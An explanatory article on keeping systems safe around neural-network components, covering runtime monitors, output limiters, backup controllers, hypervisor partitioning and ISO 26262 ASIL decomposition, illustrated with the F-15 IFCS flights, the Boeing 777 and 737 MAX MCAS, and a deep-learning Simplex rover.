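# Architectural partitioning and dissimilar redundancy around learned components

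## What does it mean to make a system safe around a learned component?

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from a written design. Usually it is a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. Driverless cars use such networks to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, and researchers have tried them for guiding aircraft to a runway and for estimating the charge left in a car's battery. An error in any of these uses can injure or kill people, so somebody has to justify confidence in the system before it goes into service. The methods industry uses to justify confidence in ordinary software work badly on neural networks.

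One response is to rely on the network as little as possible and design the rest of the system so that the whole stays safe even when the network is wrong. Architectural partitioning keeps the safety-critical parts small and separate from the rest. Dissimilar redundancy gives the same safety purpose to two or more channels that are built differently, so that one fault is less likely to defeat them all. Engineers used both long before neural networks, to protect against broken hardware and software too complicated to verify.

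### How engineers justify trust in conventional software

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the classical method, which starts from hazards, or circumstances that carry an unacceptable risk of harm. Engineers look for hazards, change the design to remove them or reduce their effects, and then look again, because a remedy can introduce new hazards, such as the failure of a fire-suppression system. This process produces requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world. Specifications state how the system will do it, and programmers write code to the specifications. Reviewers must then show that the specifications satisfy the requirements, that the code satisfies the specifications, and that any code no requirement called for, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm. An assurance case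 sets out the resulting claims, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two.

Testing alone cannot replace this work. In a commercial aircraft, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not occur more than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failure is about even. Direct testing would therefore take about 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years, and still more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. Knowledge of the design can reduce the testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case in which careful development leaves the engineers 95% confident that the system contains no faults. A test of n hours without failure then supports a prediction of about 10n more hours without failure. A new system may run for only about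 10⁵ hours in its first year, across all copies, so 10⁴ hours of testing can be enough to begin service, and experience in service then extends the prediction.

Few functions need that much care. Safety standards assign each part an integrity level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check it and rises with the harm its failure could do. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels from SIL 1 up to SIL 4. The car industry uses ASIL A up to ASIL D, and aviation uses development assurance level (DAL) E up to A. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) cites expert estimates that moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double the cost of development. It also applies a rule of IEC 61508 that gives developers an economic reason to partition a system. Where software serves functions at different levels, developers must bring all of it up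 to the highest level unless they can show that the functions are independent.

A trained network fits this scheme badly at nearly every step. Koopman and Wagner's *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* observes that the network's requirements and high-level design are implicit in its training data. Reviewers therefore have no written specification to compare with the hazards and no line of code to trace back to a requirement. They can read every number in the network and still not know why it answers as it does. Good results on the training examples may carry over to similar ones, but no strong method guarantees this, and an imperceptible change to an image can completely alter the network's answer. That leaves testing without prior knowledge of the design, which takes 115,000 years.

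### Sorting with a program that nobody has verified

Koopman and Wagner (2016) looked for a way out in the architecture. Certifying the learning algorithms themselves remained a significant challenge, in their judgement, but it seemed within reach to arrange the system so that existing software safety methods would apply. Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the clearest small example of such an arrangement. Suppose that programmers have formally verified a bubble sort, which is simple and slow, and have failed to verify a complicated program that sorts much faster. They can still use the fast one:

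1. The two programs run in separate virtual machines, so that a fault in the fast sorter cannot corrupt the slow one.
2. The fast sorter can touch the list only through a small verified object named "permute", which lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete any.
3. A timer runs, set according to the speed that the fast sorter is supposed to reach.
4. If the fast sorter finishes in time, the permute object checks that the items are in order. One pass along the list is enough, so the check takes time proportional to the list's length.
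5. If the list passes, it goes out as the result. If it fails, or the timer runs out first, the bubble sort does the job.

A list is correctly sorted when it contains the original items in order. The permute object allows the fast sorter only to rearrange the items and then checks their order, so the system can't return an incorrectly sorted list. This holds for any fast sorter, even a human being, because the proof doesn't depend on how the fast sorter works. The verified slow sorter also guarantees a minimum speed, which programmers can raise by verifying a faster one.

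Sorting is the easy case because a program can check the output completely, with little computation, before anyone uses it. The check has no effect on the outside world, and if it fails, the bubble sort can start from whatever order the failed attempt left behind. With a command to a car's steering or an aircraft's elevator, often no one can tell whether the command is correct, and once an actuator has carried it out, the vehicle's state has changed. Sha therefore has the system check the state that the command would lead to. If a simple, verified controller could keep the system stable from that state, the system allows the command, even if it is wrong. If the command might lead to instability, the system rejects it. Designs of this kind are called Simplex architectures, and they guarantee stability only where the simple controller can recover. According to Sha, engineers must also verify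 that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and that the simple controller runs on time and works correctly under every fault the designers assume.

The unverified part can be a person. Sha mentions hospital patients who dose themselves from a pump filled with potentially lethal painkillers, in a system that must be safe whatever they press. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016, in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Runtime assurance is the general name for keeping a system safe in this way,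 by monitoring an unassured component during operation and overriding it when necessary. The override does not depend on how the component reaches its decisions, so the override does not become harder to verify as the component grows more complex.

### The two sets of control laws on the Boeing 777

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose flight computers hold two sets of control laws, the formulas that turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. The normal set, which Boeing developed for the 777, gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. Sha says the secondary set derives from the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha adds that an aircraft flying under the normal laws should stay within the region where the secondary laws could keep it stable.

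*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, shows the limits of this precedent. The system enters secondary mode when so much equipment has failed that it can no longer support normal mode, for instance after a total loss of air data. Secondary mode lacks the features that deter a pilot from stalling, overspeeding or banking too far. Below it is direct mode, in which the pilot's control signals bypass the three main flight computers. Those computers compare their outputs, which can detect a computer that has computed the control laws wrongly but not a flaw in the laws themselves, since all three compute the same ones. The 777 is therefore good evidence that a regulator will accept simpler control laws as a backup. It is weaker evidence for a monitor that judges whether a sophisticated controller is behaving well, and neither of its controllers is learned.

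Three computers can also fail together. According to Flight International, they share one design, with different microprocessors inside each (Bartley calls the computing lanes identical). The American regulator, the FAA (2004), reported in an airworthiness directive on the 777 that one computer had reset itself on a test flight and that the manufacturer then reproduced single, double and triple resets in the laboratory. A triple reset forces the aircraft from normal mode straight into direct mode.

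### The parts and the patterns they form

The learned channel is the path from sensors to actuators that runs through the learned component. A monitor checks during operation whether that channel may stay in command, and a switch uses the result to select which controller's commands reach the actuators. The backup is the simpler, conventionally engineered controller that takes over when the learned channel loses command. These parts and their combinations have many other names in the literature, including doer/checker, monitor/actuator, guard, shield and safety cage. Most designs use one of four patterns or a mixture of them.

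| Pattern | What happens when the learned channel goes wrong | What safety then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Output limiter | The limiter cuts the command back to a permitted range and passes it on | Every command within the range being tolerable |
| Monitor with shutdown | The monitor cuts off the learned channel and the system goes to a safe state | The monitor, and a safe state within reach |
| Monitor with backup | The switch gives control to the backup | The monitor, the switch, the backup and a timely handover |
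| Parallel voted channels | A voter takes the majority or the middle value of several channels | The voter, and most channels being right |

A limiter can be as simple as the formula max(−1, min(1, u)), which Hobbs and colleagues give for a command u that must lie between −1 and 1. It leaves a permitted command unchanged and moves any other to the nearer end of the range. This prevents extreme commands but does not correct a command that is wrong but within the range. The 777's computers vote among three radio altimeters by using the middle reading, so one wildly false altitude does no damage. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both readings because they cannot tell which is wrong.

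In the monitored patterns, a high-integrity monitor can take the integrity requirement off the network, letting a low-integrity component carry out a high-integrity function, provided that the monitor covers the component's failures. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this condition to a network that estimates a battery's charge. A conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the estimate before it leads to thermal runaway, the most dangerous consequence of an error. If the network can fail in a way the monitor cannot stop, the network keeps part of the safety requirement. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki also point out that a checker on the same processor core as the component it checks gives no protection against random hardware faults in that core.

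### Systems that can stop and systems that must carry on

The choice between shutdown and a backup depends on what the machine can safely do after the learned channel loses control. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) distinguishes three terms engineers use for how a function responds to failure. A fail-silent function shuts off when it fails, so its errors do not spread. A fail-safe function also brings about a safe state. A fail-operational function continues to operate at the same level of safety after a specified number of faults.

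Hobbs and colleagues show that the safe end state depends on the vehicle. Ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can come to rest in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup may steer it into a holding circle clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft's backup may put it into a safe orbit. Cars can stop, but they need a suitable place to do so. *The Safety Shell* (2023) points out that a halt in the fast lane of a motorway is not a safe state, and concludes that simple fallback planners struggle on motorways.

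*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) requires that guidance in a car without an attentive driver keep working for a certain time after a component fails. One of its designs has a full-featured path at QM, the automotive grade for parts with no safety integrity requirement, and a reduced path at ASIL D. A checker compares the planned course with the range that the reduced path classifies as safe, and the reduced path takes over if the comparison fails. BMW's fail-operational system, which *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) analyses, also has two channels that can each drive the car, with the fallback kept ready. Such a backup has to do much more than an emergency brake, because it must follow the road and therefore perceive it.

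### How much credit the network should get

In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two views of where assurance should come from. The dependability perspective, which they hold, is to minimise trust in the network and put conventional or at least simpler guards around it. The trustworthiness perspective is to seek assurance of the network itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. Assurance arguments can range from pure dependability, with no credit for the network's good behaviour, to pure trustworthiness, with full credit. Bloomfield and Rushby write that both perspectives have merit when well executed, but complain that work on trustworthiness often fails to assess realistically what harm is possible and how confident we need to be that it will be prevented.

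Their case is strongest where a conventional guard can get all the information it needs. For example, if an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace, an ordinary navigation unit can detect that it is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance unit can turn it back, whatever the network commands. In a shorter position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make the point more forcefully, urging engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. They still call internal tuning of the models "welcome and necessary", and object only to treating it as sufficient.

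The main reason to work on the network as well is that a simple guard misses too much. Automatic emergency braking can prevent some forward collisions, but the American road safety agency used 37 categories of accident in a study of 5.9 million accidents. A guard that recognised more of them would probably need machine learning to perceive the road, and someone would then have to justify trusting that too. A crude guard may also intervene too often and too abruptly for people to accept. Hobbs and colleagues, who advocate runtime assurance, say that it should add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not replace it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) similarly presents monitors as a safeguard in addition to verification before use.

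Nuclear power stations show one way to combine the two kinds of effort. An operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe limits while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system stops it if safety parameters are violated. The safety guarantee depends on the shutdown system, but emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and a good limitation system makes them rare. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same layers for a self-driving car, with a learned driving system, a separate learned system concerned only with safety, and a conventional emergency backup. They do not assume that the two learned systems fail independently, since some situations are hard for both. Improving the learned systems makes harsh interventions rarer, but the strong safety claim still depends on the backup.

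## How are the network's authority and its faults confined?

A backup can rescue a vehicle only if the network has not already pushed it beyond recovery and the backup's own computer still works. Designers therefore put a conventional limiter after the network to restrict how far and how fast its commands can move the vehicle. They also isolate the network's computation so that a crash, an endless loop or a stray memory write there cannot stop or corrupt the monitor, the switch or the backup.

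### Limits on size, rate and total

A limiter can bound the size of each command, how fast the output changes, or the cumulative effect of commands. The right choice depends on whether a command sets a value or adds to it. Repeating a command to move a control surface to 5° doesn't move it any further, so limiting the size of commands also limits the position. But each command to move the surface another 1° adds to the last, so a limit on size alone doesn't bound the position.

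Suppose a faulty controller commands an aircraft's horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that sets its balance in pitch, to move 3° further nose-down every five seconds. The pilot can hold the nose up against an error of at most 4°. If a limiter cuts each command to 1°, each is harmless by itself, but the fifth comes 20 seconds after the first and brings the total to 5°. Adding a rate limit of 0.1° per second only delays the loss of control, because the stabilizer still passes 4° after 40 seconds. Limiting the total movement to, for example, 3° from the position in which the pilot last had the aircraft in balance does prevent it. Even this limit fails if some event resets the count to zero while the stabilizer stays where it is, because the controller can then add another 3°.

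### Neural networks in the controls of an F-15

NASA faced this problem when it put neural networks into the flight controls of a heavily modified F-15. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes flights in 2006 that tested whether networks could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, kept learning during flight. When the aircraft responded differently from a reference model, the networks adjusted their weights, the numbers that determine a network's output, to reduce the difference. To imitate damage, the flight computers froze one half of the moving tail or made the aircraft less stable. According to Tech Briefs, an earlier stage of the programme ran a network on flight data but sent its outputs only to the recording instruments.

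The networks added corrections to the commands of a conventionally designed research controller. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, explains that engineers capped the weights to limit the networks' authority, and set dead zones so that small errors caused no learning. But severe damage calls for large corrections, so a tight fixed limit on the output would have prevented the networks from compensating for it.

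The networks ran on a single processor with no redundant copy. Bosworth's slides, *F-15 IFCS*, show that the controllers and safety limits ran in the aircraft's four-channel flight computers, whose software belonged to a higher safety class. The engineers worried most about a hardover, a command that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. They first relied on a monitor that returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws whenever a quantity such as angle of attack, roll rate or acceleration left its permitted range.

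*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* reports that that monitor acted too late when Larson, Burken and colleagues inserted a nose-up hardover, apparently in simulation. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. With a hardover in roll, the monitor never acted, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its threshold. The pilots had asked that a disengagement never disturb trimmed flight by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

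The engineers used a "floating limiter", which checks the network's command before the aircraft has time to respond. It surrounds the command with a window that slowly follows it. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the actuators allow. If it keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the window's edge, after which it can move only as fast as the window drifts. The network can therefore make small corrections quickly but large ones only slowly. When the command reaches the edge, the limiter also stops the network's learning and starts a counter. If the command stays there for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the flight computers stop using the network and return to the conventional control laws. Fixed outer bounds trigger the same return immediately.

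With this limiter, the nose-up hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. In a simulation that combined a hardover with a failure of the canards (the small wings ahead of the main ones), the peak was 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. Loads on the forward fuselage stayed well below 80% of the design limit with the limiter and exceeded 200% without it.

The window was difficult to tune. The engineers kept it tight before a simulated failure, opened it for three seconds while the networks adapted, and then changed it again. In a few of the most severe cases, it still disengaged the network almost immediately. The engineers also wanted the flight computer to calculate structural loads as a safety monitor, but the load model needed too much memory, and Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough. Instead, the team simulated a hardover at every half-second of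 a planned manoeuvre and generally did not fly the manoeuvre if any run exceeded 80% of the design load.

In flight, the pilots found every disengagement benign. According to Bosworth's slides, the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The flights therefore show that the aircraft could return smoothly to conventional control and that the limiter sometimes acted without a network fault. The evidence that the limiter contains a hardover comes from simulation.

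The flights also showed that such a limiter can let harmful adaptation through. With half the tail frozen 2° from its balanced position, one pilot's rating for holding formation precisely worsened from 3 without the networks to 7 for sideways control with them, on a scale where 10 is worst. The other pilot's rating improved from 3 to 2. The adaptation had introduced a tendency for the pilot and the aircraft to keep overcorrecting each other, and the resulting oscillations could occur with every command within the permitted range.

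The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA later used the same general approach with machine-learning models on the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. It also reports that this system was first proven in the late 1990s and stayed unchanged when the aircraft was upgraded for those models.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and a limit that started again

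Even limited authority can become dangerous, as it did with Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which had no learned component. The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than its predecessor's, which changes how the plane pitches at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). MCAS compensated by moving the stabilizer to push the nose down during manual flight with the flaps up.

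According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the crash of Lion Air flight 610, Boeing first limited MCAS's authority to 0.6° of stabilizer movement. It raised the maximum to 2.5° when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabilizer has less effect. The stabilizer moved at 0.27° per second (FAA, 2020), so a full command took about nine seconds. The size and rate of each movement were limited, but the total was not, because each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount from its current position. When a pilot used and released the electric trim switch, MCAS reset, and it commanded another movement five seconds later if the sensor still indicated a high angle of attack.

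Boeing's safety assessment considered a faulty movement of 2.5°, but Boeing's pilots tried only 0.6° in the simulator. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one because they assumed the crew would trim out each movement. They classed the hazard as "major", one grade below the level that would have required Boeing to analyse failures in more detail. KNKT thinks this more detailed analysis could have exposed the dependence on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the higher limit moved the stabilizer much further than the original safety assessment had specified.

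On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of flight 610 read 21° higher than the right one. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew's trim inputs became too short to undo the movements but still reset the system. The recorded force on the control column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that American rules allow for a brief two-handed effort, and the crew could no longer hold altitude. On the previous flight, a different crew had landed the same aircraft with the same fault after switching off the electric trim. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, while Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds.

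Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the Ethiopian investigators identified the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by a false sensor reading. AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on MAX Crash* (2022) reports that the American investigators wanted the cause to include the crew's inadequate use of manual trim and poor control of thrust. On either account, the design relied on the crew to undo each command before the next.

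Boeing's redesign added the limit that MCAS had lacked. MCAS now activates once when the angle is high and cannot start again until the angle has fallen. It also stops moving the stabilizer while the pilot still has enough elevator movement to control the aircraft's pitch. Similarly, if a backup must recover the vehicle from a network's errors, it is sensible to limit the network to actions the backup can still counteract. The new MCAS software also compares both sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5°.

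### Keeping faults from spreading through the computer

A limiter is useful only while it runs on time with uncorrupted data. It therefore needs freedom from interference, which means that a fault in one element cannot corrupt or delay another element or starve it of resources. Safety standards require this property before parts of one system can have different integrity levels.

Memory partitioning gives each program its own region of memory, and the processor's hardware blocks any attempt to write outside it. Time partitioning gives each program fixed slots in a repeating schedule. When a slot ends, the scheduler takes the processor away, so a program stuck in an endless loop uses up only its own slots. ARINC 653 is the aviation standard for partitioning a shared computer this way. A hypervisor applies the same idea to whole operating systems, running each in a virtual machine with its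 own share of the hardware. One virtual machine can run Linux, which neural-network software usually needs, while another runs a small real-time system for the safety functions.

Partitions do not help if a program stops producing answers, so engineers add a watchdog, a timer that the program must restart at regular intervals. If the timer runs out, it resets the computer or triggers a handover. A watchdog can detect that a program has stopped responding or is running late, but it cannot detect wrong answers from a program that restarts the timer on schedule.

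Hardware that the partitions share is a weaker point. Processor cores often use the same cache, a small fast memory, and the same bus to main memory. A large network can push the backup's data out of the cache and fill the bus with traffic. This doesn't corrupt the backup's data, but it may make the backup miss its deadline. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that graphics processors shorten the average response but make individual delays vary widely, and that running several networks on one accelerator makes the variation worse. A hypervisor can reduce the interference by dividing the cache and reserving memory bandwidth for each virtual machine.

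Separate hardware is the more thorough remedy. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) point out in *S3A* that early Simplex designs ran both controllers and the switching logic as application software on one computer, so the guarantee also depended on the operating system working correctly. System-level Simplex moves the backup and the decision logic to a separate device, in their case an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. The backup can then keep working even if the main computer crashes or an attacker takes it over completely.

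Mohan and colleagues built a prototype for an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps balancing it. Their separate, trusted device also timed the main controller's program and could detect deviations as small as 0.6 microseconds, which might reveal an intruder's code before the pendulum moved. This works because a conventional control program takes nearly the same time on every cycle. A network on a graphics processor would be much harder to check this way because its delays vary. The design also assumes that only authorised engineers can reach the trusted device.

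### A deep-learning Simplex on one chip

Separate computers add weight, cost and power consumption, all of which are tightly limited on small robots and drones. Nesti and colleagues therefore kept everything on one chip and used a hypervisor named CLARE to divide it. The "rich" domain runs the network under Linux, and the designers assume that anything in it may fail or be attacked. The "safe" domain holds the monitor, the switch and the backup, and it alone operates the motors. The network receives measurements through one channel and returns its commands through another.

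The first test system was a pendulum on a rotating arm. The network had only 769 parameters and ran on three processor cores. The safe domain had one core and a small real-time operating system. Every two milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the backup could still recover the pendulum from its current state and whether a new command had arrived from the network. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control.

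In 10,000 measurements, the trip from the safe domain to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds, so the slowest trip left a margin of about 24 microseconds. The measurements don't prove a maximum, and a slightly slower trip would miss the cycle. The safe domain can tolerate that because a missing command also triggers the backup. The designers admit that a full guarantee would require the monitor to check the predicted next state, but it checks only the present one to save computing time. They never saw this cause a failure.

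Their other machine was a small rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its safe domain used a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and applied conventional speed limits. As the rover neared an obstacle, the limit fell to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally the rover stopped until a person allowed it to continue. In one test the network's side commanded nearly the top speed of 3 metres per second towards a wall, and the rover stopped in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safe domain triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. Messages between the domains added almost no delay, with more than 99% of 10,000 round trips taking 10 microseconds or less.

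The team also simulated an attack by doubling the network's output, which raised the top speed it could command from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more but finished the course, while the safe domain slowed it near the walls. This tested the speed limits more than the isolation, since the attacker only changed a setting that the rich domain already offered and did not try to break through the hypervisor. The test also points to a weakness in how the side zones were sized. The designers had kept them small partly to avoid needless stops in a narrow corridor and partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. But that limit was inside the network, in the domain they had declared untrustworthy, and the attack removed it.

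The rover is weaker evidence for an aircraft or a car for two other reasons. Its safe domain ran a reduced Linux and ROS 2, a robotics software package that the team found complicated and sometimes unpredictable, so that domain would be hard to verify to a high integrity level. Both networks were also small enough to run on ordinary processor cores, so the team did not test interference from a shared accelerator.

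### A wrong command delivered on time

Where isolation works, a fault on the network's side can affect the rest of the system only through a missing, late or wrong command. A timer detects missing and late commands, but the hypervisor cannot distinguish a wrong command that arrives on time from a correct one. The rover's channels carried the doubled speeds as promptly as the normal ones, and only the limits in the safe domain reduced them.

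Boeing's MCAS is the clearest case of a fault that partitioning could not contain. The software ran on schedule and calculated what it was designed to, but from a false sensor reading, so even a perfect partition would not have stopped its nose-down commands. Comparing the two sensors would have blocked those commands, and limiting their total effect would have left the pilots able to fly the aircraft.

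## How does ASIL decomposition give the network a low integrity level?

If a limiter keeps a car safe whatever the network commands, engineers should not have to develop the network to the highest integrity level. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, sets the rules for making that claim. It covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Through ASIL decomposition, engineers can split one demanding safety requirement between redundant elements and develop some of those elements less rigorously. The most uneven split keeps one element at full rigour and leaves the other at QM, which requires only ordinary quality management.

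### From a hazard to an ASIL

Engineers start by rating a malfunction in a particular driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may well not survive. Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and runs from E1 to E4, where E4 covers situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C1 to C3, where C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. ISO 26262 uses a table to convert the three ratings into an integrity level, but adding their numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

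A violent, unwanted steering movement at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which makes it ASIL D. If most drivers could keep control of the car (C2), it would be ASIL C. The rating passes to a safety goal, here preventing the movement, and then to every requirement that engineers derive from that goal. An ASIL therefore belongs to a requirement, and a component has one only because of the requirements it must meet. *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) lists as a common misconception the idea that a manufacturer can build a part to a certain ASIL for use in any system.

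*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 26262 sets numerical limits for hardware failures but prescribes methods for software, such as coding guidelines, static analysis and deliberate fault injection, so a software ASIL is not a failure rate either. Many of these methods need a written specification or code that a person can follow. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calculates what share of the methods is lost when these are missing, giving more weight to the methods that ISO recommends more strongly. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods no longer apply. With a specification but no way to interpret the component, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but about three-quarters of the verification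 methods do not.

A network that recognises pedestrians usually lacks both. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* that even where a method still applies to a network, this kind of analysis does not show how well the method catches the new types of failure. Developers therefore have no settled way to bring such a network up to ASIL B, let alone D, which makes QM very attractive.

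### The permitted splits and their conditions

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) sets out the permitted splits in Part 9 of the standard, and the 2018 edition kept them.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

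The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the original safety goal. It stays the same through further splits, so C(D) can become B(D) + A(D) but never B(C) + A(C). It is a reminder that the hazard is as serious as before and that some requirements still depend on the original level. A split does not relax the limits on random hardware failures, for instance. For an ASIL D goal, the usual target is fewer than one dangerous hardware failure in 10⁸ hours, and two B(D) channels together must still meet it. Decomposition reduces only the work of preventing systematic faults, which are mistakes in the specification, design or code.

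ISO attaches two main conditions to decomposition. Each of the new requirements must satisfy the original requirement "by itself", so that if one element fails completely, the other still prevents the hazard. The elements must also be sufficiently independent. If they are not, both inherit the original ASIL. Two copies of the same program generally fail this condition because they contain the same mistakes.

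Engineers show independence through a dependent failure analysis. They look for any single cause that could make both elements fail, and for any way the failure of one could cause the other to fail. Likely causes include a shared power supply, clock, sensor or software library, and a specification error that both teams copied. When they find such a cause, they must remove it, control its effects or show that it leads to a safe state. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) added guidance on this analysis and an annex with a framework for finding dependent failures.

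Three further rules matter for designs with a monitor and a backup. When engineers split a requirement between a function and its safety mechanism, the mechanism should receive the higher level because, according to ISO, safety mechanisms are generally smaller and simpler. The switch that selects between channels generally cannot be part of the split, so it stays at ASIL D for an ASIL D goal. If turning an element off would not prevent the hazard, as in a car with no attentive driver, engineers must show that the remaining elements will be available when needed.

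Favaro and Piovesan show that independence can be hard to achieve even without a network. Their example is a function that turns on an electric motor. Turning it on by mistake is an ASIL D hazard, but only above a certain speed. They first considered running the safety check at ASIL D and the application software at QM on one processor. But the two would have shared an operating system, firmware, memory and arithmetic unit, which raised too many problems. They then moved the check to a separate chip that disables the motor's driver circuit above the speed threshold. This chip can be a simple programmable gate array with its own clock and power supply and no operating system, and it costs about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor. All the application software can then stay at QM. Two processors at B(D) would have been too expensive, partly because each would have needed differently designed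 software.

### A steering network behind a torque limiter

Suppose a network uses camera images of the road to add steering torque that helps an attentive driver stay in lane. The example below uses invented numbers but follows the steps ISO 26262 requires.

1. The hazard is a sudden, strong torque at motorway speed, which could turn the car into a barrier before the driver reacts. It rates S3, E4 and C3, so it is ASIL D.
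2. The safety goal is that the network's added torque must never exceed what the driver can easily override. Trials with drivers put this at 3 newton metres, provided that the torque builds up gradually.
3. The engineers choose D(D) + QM(D). A conventional torque limiter gets the ASIL D requirement. The network also has to keep its requests within the limit, but ordinary quality management is enough for that.
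4. The limiter cuts every request to 3 newton metres and restricts how quickly the torque can change. If requests stop arriving or make no sense, it blocks them, and the driver steers with ordinary power steering.
5. The engineers check that the limiter meets the goal by itself. They can imagine replacing the network with a random number generator: the driver would feel the wheel twitch but could still override it.
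6. The dependent failure analysis checks that the network cannot affect the limiter except by sending requests. The limiter has its own processor, clock and power supply. If the limit changes with speed, the speed signal must also meet ASIL D, and so must everything between the limiter and the steering motor that could itself add torque.

If all six steps hold, the QM rating is sound regardless of how the network was trained or how often it misreads the lane markings, because the driver can override any torque that a misreading can produce.

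The result depends on the driver, much as Boeing's MCAS depended on its pilots. A steady torque of 2 newton metres is well within the limit, but it could steer the car into the next lane if nobody is holding the wheel. A self-driving car would need a different safety goal, such as staying on the road, and the limiter cannot achieve that alone because it has no information about where the road is.

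### The same split and a missed pedestrian

Now suppose the car has no human driver and the network drives it through a town. The hazard is that the network fails to notice a pedestrian crossing the road, which we treat as a malfunction for now. Nobody in the car is ready to brake, pedestrians are common in towns, and a collision could be fatal, so the hazard again rates ASIL D.

The torque limiter cannot stop the car from hitting the pedestrian if the network has not detected them, even when the limiter works perfectly. The network then commands the car to continue straight ahead at the same speed, which is within every limit on steering and braking. The limiter therefore does not meet the safety goal by itself, so D(D) + QM(D) is no longer a valid split and the network inherits the whole of ASIL D.

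To make a split valid again, the engineers need a second element that can detect pedestrians and stop the car. If it can do this by itself at ASIL D, the network can return to QM. If it reaches only B(D), the network must reach B(D) as well. One option is a conventional check that uses radar or lidar to brake for any solid object within stopping distance. It would not need to distinguish pedestrians from other objects, but it would need to detect every pedestrian early enough to stop, including one who steps out from behind a parked van.

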